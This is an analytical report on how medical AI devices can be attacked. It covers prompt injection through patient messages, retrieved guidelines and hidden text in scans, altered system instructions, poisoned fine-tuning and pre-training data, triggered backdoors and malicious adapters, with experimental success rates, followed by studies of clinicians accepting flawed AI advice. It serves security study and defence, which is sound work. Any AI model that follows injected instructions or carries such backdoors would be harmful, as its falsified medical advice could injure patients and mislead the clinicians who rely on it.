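| Model | Direct attacks: success | Direct attacks: severe harm | Indirect attacks: success | Indirect attacks: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
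| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Meditron-70B (trained for medicine) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 62.7% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | 70.1% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

The two measures are close for direct attacks but far apart for indirect ones. With Qwen-2.5-72B, about half of the indirect attacks succeeded, but few led to severe harm. The benchmark can't show whether altered documents are less dangerous than altered questions, because its two kinds of attack involve different medical tasks. Of the 644 direct attacks, 600 concern emergency triage, where a wrong answer can easily be fatal. Most of the indirect attacks concern questions about guidelines and evidence.

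The absolute rates are even less reliable. Across all the attacks and defences, the judge gave a readable score only 73 per cent of the time, and the researchers counted every unreadable score as unsafe. This rule is cautious, but it badly distorts some results. The published figures imply that, in 67 direct attacks on Meditron-70B, the judge found severe harm in 10 and gave no readable score for 53, so unreadable scores account for most of that model's 94 per cent rate.

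Changing the judge also changed the scores. Of the readable scores for Qwen-2.5-72B's answers to direct attacks, 60 per cent from the main judge indicated severe harm, compared with none from two alternative judges. Two physicians graded 300 answers and agreed in 97 per cent of cases on whether the harm was severe, which shows that people can apply the scale consistently but not that the judge does. Lee, Jang and Choi accept that the absolute rates depend on the judge. Their benchmark is more useful for working out how to measure harm than for estimating how often a device would cause it.

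GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no severe cases, which is encouraging, but each was tested with only 64 indirect attacks. A true rate of nearly 5 per cent could still produce none in that many attacks. The judge also classed about 80 per cent of both models' answers as refusals. A refusal protects the patient from the attacker's advice but leaves the doctor without an answer, so an attacker could still disrupt care. For GPT-5.5, the refusals and successful attacks add up to more than 100 per cent, so the judge must have rated at least a fifth of the answers as both refusals and moderately harmful. This makes the 40.6 per cent attack success rate hard to interpret.

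Every indirect test in MPIB gives the model the altered document directly. A real attacker would first have to get the document into the device's library, and the search function would then have to select it. The researchers checked the search step with collections of ten documents, and three search tools consistently ranked the altered one in the top three. A hospital library may hold thousands of documents, so the search function could be much less likely to select the altered one there.

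*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test, built on 500 simulated hospital cases, in which models had to choose the more trustworthy of two guideline extracts, one authentic and one altered. A device may retrieve only the altered version, which is harder to judge without an authentic one for comparison.

### Text hidden in an image

Devices that interpret images can also read text in them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, used this to make models overlook cancer. They took liver scans from nine patients with clearly visible cancer and added instructions to the accompanying message, to the scan or to an image that the model saw just before it. Some of the text in the images was so small or faint that a person would probably miss it.

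The team made 297 attacks on four models. GPT-4o missed the cancer in 19 per cent of tests with untouched scans and in 89 per cent of tests with an attack. The miss rate rose from 22 to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 26 to 61 per cent for Reka Core and from 52 to 70 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Even without an attack, all four models missed too many cancers to read scans unaided.

The published version, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), extended the experiment to 594 attacks and six types of image, including skin photographs and microscope slides. Attacks worked on every type. GPT-4o's miss rate again reached 89 per cent, compared with 22 per cent without an attack. Faint writing worked about as well as plain writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core but less well on the two Claude models.

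The attack changes only the model's description of the scan. The cancer remains visible, so a radiologist who looks at the scan has a good chance of catching the error. The danger is greater if a clinician reads only the device's draft report, or if the device sets the order in which radiologists see scans. In the earlier experiments with fake lung tumours, by contrast, the attacker altered the anatomy shown in the scan and fooled radiologists as well as software.

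All four models date from 2024, so these results are out of date. Clusmann and colleagues nevertheless expected the weakness to last, because the attack relies on the model following instructions in its input, as developers designed it to do. They found that a prompt demanding ethical behaviour cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65 to 28 per cent, but it did not work on the other three models.

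### Do the older rates still hold?

Laboratories now publish the results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra failed to resist 0.01 per cent of direct attacks and 0.21 per cent of indirect ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to resist about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

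GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, did not improve as much. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that it also resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks but failed against 2.87 per cent of indirect ones. That failure rate is nearly 14 times Astra's. A manufacturer that switches between two models of the same generation could greatly change how exposed its device is to indirect attacks.

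OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so its models may resist GPT-Red's attacks better than those of a person who tries different methods. Gray Swan, an outside company, supplied a harder test with 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0 per cent chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had earlier reported that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

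An attack's chance of success can depend as much on the setting and the number of attempts as on the model. VentureBeat describes February 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the 78.6 per cent figure suggests that nearly every attempt failed on some tasks while others were much easier to attack.

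These percentages are not directly comparable with the 94.4 per cent from the Asan study. OpenAI tests medical answers and prompt injection separately. Its health tests score the quality of Astra's answers, while Gray Swan's attacks are designed to make the model steal data, damage systems or make unauthorised payments. These are visible actions that the user never requested, so they may be easier for a model to detect than a small change in a dose. TechRepublic also cautions that OpenAI's figures describe attempts in its own test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in a real product.

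The newest models resist commands in documents much better than those of 2024 and 2025, so injected text probably changes their advice less than 94 per cent of the time, though the rate for medical advice may be higher than 0.21 per cent. A device may also run on an older or smaller model than those with the best results, particularly if its manufacturer has to retest the device before changing models. Resistance to commands also offers little protection against a plausible false fact.

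### Can an attacker change someone else's advice?

Some of the highest success rates come from direct attacks, in which users attack their own chats. When the user is an adult alone at home, any harm falls mostly on that user. A person who works hard to make a chatbot recommend thalidomide knows that the recommendation is worthless. High success rates in such tests are therefore weak evidence of danger to anyone else.

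The objection does not apply when one person types and another bears the consequences. Clinicians use devices to make decisions about patients, and parents use them for their children. A patient might manipulate a device to obtain opioids and sell them. An abusive partner who has the patient's phone can type messages that the device will treat as the patient's.

The words in a user's message may also come from somebody else. Patients paste in letters and web pages that they have not read closely, and Clusmann and colleagues note that a malicious browser extension could alter what a user sends. In the Asan experiment, which simulated this kind of interference, the patient's message contained instructions that the simulated patient had not written.

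A third party can therefore reach a patient through any of the four routes, but the routes require different kinds of access and could affect different numbers of people.

| Route | How a third party could use it | Whose advice could change |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Control the user's browser or phone, or supply text that the user pastes in | Usually one user; many if a popular browser extension is malicious |
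| Patient record | Send a letter or message that staff or software add to the record | Usually one patient |
| Retrieved guideline | Alter a source that the device searches, or add a document to it | Any patient whose case leads the device to retrieve it |
| Image | Alter a scan at an outside imaging provider, on a disc or during transfer | Usually one patient; more if the attacker controls the provider's system |

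Indirect injection has already worked against a widely used product, the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross reports that a flaw called EchoLeak meant hidden instructions could extract a user's data without the user doing anything. The flaw threatened confidentiality rather than the accuracy of advice. The medical experiments were all simulations, so they do not show how easily an attacker could get text into a working hospital device.

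Altering a guideline could be worthwhile for an attacker even at a low success rate, because a device may retrieve the same guideline for many patients. If a device retrieved an altered guideline for 1,000 patients, and medical attacks succeeded as often as those in OpenAI's indirect tests, about two answers would be altered with GPT-6 Astra and about 29 with GPT-6 Sol. The attacker could not choose which patients received the altered answers, and the hospital would find it hard to connect a few bad answers among so many normal ones.

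## How can tampering with the model, its data or its instructions change its advice?

A change to the device itself, unlike an altered letter or guideline, can affect every patient, whatever their records contain, and lasts until someone finds and reverses it. An attacker could rewrite the system instructions, corrupt the model's training data, or edit the trained model.

### How false examples change what a model learns

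A language model stores what it has learned as weights, billions of numbers that determine the score of each possible next token. Developers set most of these in pre-training, when software runs the model through a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples. Model developers use it to teach a model to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests, and device manufacturers can use it to adapt the model to a medical task.

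At each step, the software calculates how badly the model predicted the next token:

loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose that, partway through a sentence about a vaccine, the model gives "safe" a probability of 90 per cent and "dangerous" 10 per cent. A document that continues with "safe" produces a loss of 0.1, and a poisoned one that continues with "dangerous" produces a loss of 2.3. The software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so the false document moves them further than the true one does. But as "dangerous" becomes more likely, the true documents push back harder. In a simplified case with *t* true documents and *f* false ones on the same point, the two forces balance when

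probability of the false word = *f* / (*f* + *t*)

If a model chose words in proportion to how often they appeared in its training documents, an attacker who added 100 false documents to 9,900 true ones would get a 1 per cent chance of the false word. This is only a rough guide, because real models also generalise from one topic to another, but it shows why the same number of false documents has less effect on a subject that many true documents already cover.

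A backdoor avoids that competition. It changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the input. If the phrase occurs nowhere else in the training data, *t* is zero, and the model learns about it only from the attacker. The device behaves normally for the manufacturer's testers and for patients whose records lack the phrase.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Effect on the device's advice |
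|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The manufacturer's settings, or the supplier that hosts them | The model follows the new text for every user |
| Pre-training data | Web pages or other sources that the model's developer collects | False claims become more likely, or a backdoor forms |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples from the manufacturer, a hospital or a contractor | The model learns wrong answers for a particular task |
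| Weights | The model file, or a site from which manufacturers download it | Answers change although the instructions and training data are clean |
| Any of the last three, to plant a backdoor | The same, plus some way for the trigger to reach the device | Only inputs that contain the trigger get altered advice |

### Altered system instructions

Rewriting the system instructions takes the least technical skill, since the attacker only has to edit some prose. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) measured how far such an edit changes medical advice. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital's critical care database and kept about 200 for testing. For each patient, they asked a model whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, what diagnosis and drugs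 to suggest, and which tests the patient needed. They then added a harmful instruction that the user of a finished product would not see, telling the model to advise against the vaccine, to prescribe a painkiller and a blood thinner that are dangerous together, or to order a long list of scans.

The altered instructions reduced the share of patients to whom GPT-4 recommended the vaccine from 100 per cent to 3.98 per cent, or about 8 people. The share for whom it suggested the dangerous drug pair rose from 0.50 to 80.60 per cent, and recommendations for MRI scans rose from 25 to 89 per cent. The altered answers included ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

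GPT-4 is now an old model. The preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), names a version from June 2023, and the published paper names one from April 2024. For publication, the team repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, which are newer but also date from 2024. The table includes results from a second attack, poisoned fine-tuning.

| Model and advice | Unaltered | Altered instructions | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
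|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, vaccine | 100.00% | 3.98% | 99.50% | 2.49% |
| GPT-4, dangerous drug pair | 0.50% | 80.60% | 1.00% | 77.11% |
| GPT-4o, vaccine | 88.06% | 6.47% | 99.50% | 20.40% |
| GPT-4o, dangerous drug pair | 1.00% | 61.19% | 0.50% | 60.20% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, vaccine | 99.50% | 2.50% | 100.00% | 12.94% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, dangerous drug pair | 3.00% | 86.00% | 5.47% | 94.53% |

The newer models were no safer overall. GPT-4o suggested the drug pair less often than GPT-4 did, and Llama-3.3 suggested it more often.

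These results largely measure how well a model follows instructions, because the altered instructions specified what to recommend. In PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model that followed instructions poorly, altered instructions raised the rate of dangerous prescriptions only from 2.5 to 11.4 per cent, though poisoned fine-tuning raised it to 74 per cent.

Recent progress against prompt injection may therefore be little help against an attacker who edits the system instructions, because models are trained to give those instructions the most weight. A 2026 model might refuse an instruction to prescribe a notorious drug combination, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. It may be less likely to refuse a sentence that plays down the risk of bleeding, because a manufacturer might legitimately write something similar.

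The patient's details can also limit the attack. GPT-4 was harder to manipulate into advising against the vaccine on a second set of patients, taken from published case reports. Those reports often describe how the patient fared after treatment, which left less room to speculate about complications.

### Poisoned fine-tuning, and why benchmark scores barely moved

In the second attack, Yang and colleagues changed the models' weights instead of their instructions. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions paired with the answers that the altered instructions had produced for 1,000 patients. The resulting models gave harmful advice even with clean instructions, so a manufacturer who checked the instructions would find nothing wrong.

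An attacker could do this by controlling the fine-tuning or by distributing a model that had already been through it. Adding a few bad examples to somebody else's data would achieve less. When the researchers mixed clean and poisoned examples, harmful advice became more common as the share of poisoned examples grew. For CT scans and X-rays the increase levelled off only at around 75 per cent poisoned examples, and for the vaccine it continued. This is to be expected of an attack without a special trigger, because the clean examples train the model to give the opposite answer to the same question.

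The team then gave the GPT-4o versions three standard medical tests. On MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, the model with poisoned vaccine advice scored 78.9 per cent, compared with 81.9 for its clean counterpart. The model that prescribed the dangerous drug pair scored 80.2, compared with 80.8. The model that ordered needless scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart, at 81.5 compared with 80.2.

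Scores moved so little because a benchmark averages over many subjects and the poison affected one:

change in score = share of questions affected × change in accuracy on those questions

Suppose 5 of an exam's 1,000 questions concern the dangerous drug pair, and poisoning makes the model answer all 5 wrong instead of right. Its score falls by half a percentage point, less than the standard error of about 1.1 points that the researchers report for MedQA. The poisoned examples don't contradict the rest of the model's medical knowledge, so it keeps that knowledge. The exam may also miss the poisoning because its questions are multiple choice, while the poisoned examples trained the model to respond to requests for advice about a patient note.

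Two of the nine comparisons showed drops that chance does not easily explain. Poisoning the vaccine advice lowered the score on a test called MedMCQA by 3.7 points, and poisoning the prescribing advice lowered the score on PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, by 6.5 points. A manufacturer would still struggle to use such a drop as a warning. The three clean models' PubMedQA scores ranged from 61.6 to 67.7 per cent, a spread almost as large as the biggest drop. A manufacturer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data also has no clean model to compare with.

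### Medical misinformation in pre-training data

Few outsiders can reach a manufacturer's fine-tuning data, but anyone can publish medical misinformation on the web. In January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a simulated attack using that route. They implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The dataset was The Pile, which contains respectable medical sources such as PubMed, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

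Researchers at NYU Langone used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The resulting model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content, which NYU Langone describes as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) notes that a model corrupted in this way isn't easy to discover.

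The false articles made up a tiny share of the data, and their effect was also small compared with that of altered instructions. If 4.8 per cent is a relative increase, a model that gave 100 harmful answers to a set of questions would give about 105 after the attack. An attacker could not count on any one patient receiving bad advice. If the model had millions of users, though, the extra answers could do a lot of harm, and they would look like the errors that the model already made. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. A developer that filters its data differently might remove more or fewer of the false articles.

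### How few documents can plant a backdoor?

The share of training data an attacker must poison is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty if the dataset keeps growing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. In these documents, a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish.

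With 250 documents, every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents worked about equally well across model sizes, although they made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The simplified balance between true and false documents suggests that this is because extra clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to dilute what the model learns about it.

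The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly.

None of these backdoors produced false medical advice. The models wrote gibberish, switched from English to German or complied with requests they should have refused. A doctor would notice gibberish, so in a medical device that attack would threaten availability more than clinical judgment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, or whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. When they continued pre-training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened.

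### What later tests found

Work published in 2026 fills some of those gaps, though none of it tests clinical advice. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors could survive later training on clean data without lowering benchmark scores. With one type of trigger, a model with 4 billion weights performed the attacker's action at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests, compared with 10.5 per cent for another type. The poison in that test made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, about 240 times as many tokens as in Souly's 250 documents, although the attack sometimes worked with far less.

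Some backdoors do not survive further training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger worked more than 90 per cent of the time. When they poisoned only 0.5 per cent, a further round of clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated the backdoor. A manufacturer can't assume that its own fine-tuning will either preserve or remove an inherited flaw.

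The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour they want. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested whether poisoned examples could pass on a general tendency to give harmful answers. In training sets of about 30,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones had no such effect, and between 750 and 3,000 had a weak effect that did not appear in every run. The figure of 250 therefore applies to simple, triggered behaviour, and nobody has shown that it holds for a subtle change in prescribing.

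Getting documents into the pre-training data is a separate obstacle. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a false comment on a randomly chosen web page would end up in a training dataset. They found a comment section on 3.4 per cent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the quality filters:

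0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which is a lot for a person but feasible for automated software. The researchers simulated the process on stored pages and posted nothing on live sites.

They also trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, including one vaccine maker over another. The raw models picked up the bias. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and models with 709 million or more weights kept less than 15 per cent. In Hu's experiments, however, larger models were easier to attack. A triggered action and a general preference may respond differently to later training, so neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how well false dosing advice would persist in a much larger model.

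### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can replace the model file can change the model's advice without tampering with its training data. Each layer of the model multiplies a list of numbers that represents the text so far by a table of weights. By changing selected weights, an attacker can make the numbers that represent a drug lead to the wrong property, such as "safe in pregnancy". In an early test on medical models, Han, Nebelung and colleagues found that a false medical fact planted in this way spread to related answers (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024). A false fact about one drug could therefore distort advice on questions the attacker never considered, which might also expose the attack sooner.

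The altered file can be small. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the open models with adapters, which leave the original table of weights *W* alone and add a correction built from two narrow tables, *A* and *B*:

output = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With the adapter width the team used, *A* and *B* together contain about one million, or 1.6 per cent as many. A manufacturer could confirm that its foundation model is genuine and still run a malicious adapter on top of it.

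*BAPLe++* (2026) describes an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Developers can adapt a medical foundation model by training a prompt, which is a set of numbers that the model processes with each input. Medical data are scarce and full fine-tuning is expensive, so a hospital might send its labelled examples to an outside company and get a prompt back, or download one from a public repository. Either prompt could contain a backdoor, even though the hospital's data would be clean, the model would match the original, and tests on normal cases would show nothing wrong.

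Backdoors have also worked in models that read health records. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, an attack in which researchers added a trigger to some of the training records and changed the correct answers attached to them. The model then handled ordinary records normally but failed on those with the trigger. Because it chose from a fixed set of answers, the result is stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for how a device that writes advice would behave.

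### Routes into health care data

Hospitals have more people contributing to their data than most organisations do. In their review *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues point out that radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators can all add or change records as part of their jobs. An insider in one of these roles could tamper with the data without access to the model's code.

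The review combines measurements from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 with the reviewers' own projections, and the two are easy to confuse. According to the review, attackers in these studies typically needed 100 to 500 poisoned samples and succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time. The review lists these results under headings such as clinical documentation and decision support, but most of the experiments used general language tasks or everyday photographs, and only some used medical images. The results show that the types of model used in health care are vulnerable, but they don't measure how often attacks would succeed in a hospital.

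The projections are eight invented scenarios. The table shows the five that concern diagnosis or treatment advice most directly, with the reviewers' estimates of how long each would take to discover.

| Route | Possible attacker | Projected result | Projected time to discovery | Reviewers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that a hospital adds to its archive for retraining | Insider | Missed pneumonia in chosen groups of patients | 6–12 months | Medium |
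| Staff feedback on a model's answers | Insider | Biased medication advice | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Joint training by several hospitals | One compromised hospital | Misclassified rare cancers at all of them | Over a year | Medium |
| AI-written notes of staged patient visits | A group of recruited "patients" | Biased diagnoses in later models | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Pre-training at a supplier | A state, a competitor or an insider | A flaw in systems at 50–200 institutions | Over a year | Medium |

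The reviewers gave no scenario high confidence, which they reserve for those directly supported by health care studies. They base the discovery times on expert judgment, not on past attacks. The estimate for staff feedback also seems to understate how much poisoned data an attacker would need. It assumes that 100 to 200 poisoned examples among 1,000 to 5,000 would bias medication advice in response to subtle cues in the patient's presentation. Yang and colleagues needed a much larger share of poisoned examples to get the full effect on clinical advice, though their attack used no trigger. A distinctive cue would need fewer examples but would apply to fewer patients.

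Building a model in-house would not remove the problem. Abtahi and colleagues note that a hospital's own staff can poison its data as easily as a vendor's staff can, and that in-house projects usually start from somebody else's foundation model.

### When the supplier is the way in

In the review's supplier scenario, an attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples during the pre-training of a foundation model. Hospitals and manufacturers then license the model, adapt it and pass the flaw on to patients. Each hospital or manufacturer might see only a few odd cases and have no reason to connect them to odd cases elsewhere.

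Abtahi and colleagues cite no real attack of this kind on a medical model. Their precedent is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders broke into a software company's build process and the company unknowingly distributed the altered software to thousands of organisations. The case shows that a trusted supplier can deliver an attack along with its product, but not that a poisoned model would keep its flaw through each customer's fine-tuning. The 2026 experiments on that question had mixed results.

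How quickly a change spreads depends on how the supplier delivers the model. If devices send their requests to the supplier's servers, a change there can affect all of them the same day, unless a manufacturer has arranged to stay on a fixed version. A manufacturer that runs its own copy receives the change only when it installs a new version. Waiting to update protects it from a recent compromise but also prolongs any compromise already in its copy.

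The harm would also vary from device to device. A backdoor triggered by an English phrase may never activate in a product that reads only scans. A poisoned model can do less damage in a product like UpDoc, which has a fixed dose calculation, than in one that writes its own treatment advice.

### Telling a malicious change from an ordinary update

A supplier's routine updates can alter medical advice too. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, without any attack, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for all of the test patients and Llama-2 70B recommended it for 8 per cent. A manufacturer that switched from GPT-4 to Llama-2 70B would see almost as large a fall as the attack on GPT-4 caused. Fine-tuning Llama-2 70B on clean examples raised its rate from 8 to 87 per cent. Both are older models, and few manufacturers would make that switch, but the size of a change in advice is clearly little help in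 judging whether anyone intended harm.

An attack differs from an ordinary update in who made the change and why. In an update, the supplier decides to change the model, records what it did and can explain the purpose, whereas an attacker makes the change without authority or conceals what it does. Outsiders may find it hard to distinguish the two. A supplier's unannounced improvement to its hosted model can look more suspicious than a malicious change inside an announced and properly signed release, like the one in the SolarWinds attack.

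The pattern of errors can give investigators some evidence of an attack. A targeted attack might favour one company's drug or fail one group of patients while leaving the rest of the advice unchanged. But models that have not been tampered with also perform worse for some groups, and Abtahi and colleagues warn that investigators could mistake poisoning for a known disparity. A new guideline can also change prescribing as abruptly as an attack.

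An authorised update can also carry an attack. Suppose a manufacturer retrains its device on the latest records from the hospitals that use it, and an insider at one hospital has planted false examples among them. The manufacturer approves, documents and releases the new version as usual. Its documentation would show an authorised update, and the only trace of the attack would be in the training data.

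## Do clinicians and patients notice altered advice, or act on it?

Altered advice harms a patient only if a person or an automated step acts on it. In experiments, doctors and members of the public often accepted wrong advice from AI, though how often depended heavily on the task. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias".

### From the screen to the patient

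Suppose an attacker has made a device recommend restarting a blood thinner too early. Before the patient receives the drug, a doctor has to see the recommendation, believe it, decide whether to check it, and write the order. The error can stop at any of these steps. If the device gives 100 altered recommendations, and doctors read 70 and correct 40 of those, the other 30 they read still reach patients.

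Doctors ignore much of what AI offers them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers hospital pilots of software that drafts replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent.

Some products can affect care without anyone first assessing their output. When software sets the order in which a radiologist sees scans, a patient can wait longer without anyone deciding to trust the ranking. In UpDoc, a false glucose reading can change the insulin dose before anyone judges whether the reading is plausible.

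### Trials with planted errors

The experiment closest to a real attack is the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

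The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the adjusted differences there were about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. Only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

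Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but 20 hours were not enough to prevent the errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians received ChatGPT advice with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the output of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians could therefore catch more errors with warnings than they did without them. The trial had no group with error-free advice, so it's unclear how much of the errors' effect on scores the warnings removed.

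Doctors also let errors through in routine correspondence. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. The low use of drafts in the hospital pilots is only partly reassuring, because a doctor can edit a draft's tone and length and still leave a clinical error in it.

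Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment did not involve a language model, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice. But the sequence of correct suggestions followed by errors resembles an attack on a device that its users have already learned to trust.

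### Why citations can make wrong advice more convincing

A doctor who is unsure about an answer may look at the sources the device cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how cited sources affect judgment. They built an assistant called CORA that bases its answers on passages it retrieves from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors, so the study covered only the errors CORA made on its own.

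Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, so the physicians had good reason to take the advice seriously. However, in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Physicians did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one of the passages supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have differed in other ways.

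Altered guidelines could make this problem worse. CORA's wrong answers had no real support in its sources, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. If an attacker has changed the guideline itself, a doctor who checks the citation will find the same false statement there, which will seem to confirm the answer. No experiment here tested this, but it follows from how retrieval works. To catch the error, the doctor would need a copy of the guideline from another source.

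The study may also understate how far doctors defer in practice. Chanda and colleagues made the physicians assess every passage, which a busy doctor might not do. They hid the names of the guidelines, and seeing those names might have made the passages more persuasive.

### Clinicians who resisted

In one of the largest experiments, wrong suggestions from an AI model barely changed physicians' diagnostic accuracy, with or without a written explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin diseases and asked for up to three diagnoses. An image-recognition model suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong in about a fifth of cases, and some of the physicians also received an explanation written by a language model.

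Part of this resilience may come from the difficulty of the task. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another would also get the same score. Still, medical students deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did on the same task, which suggests that clinical experience helped.

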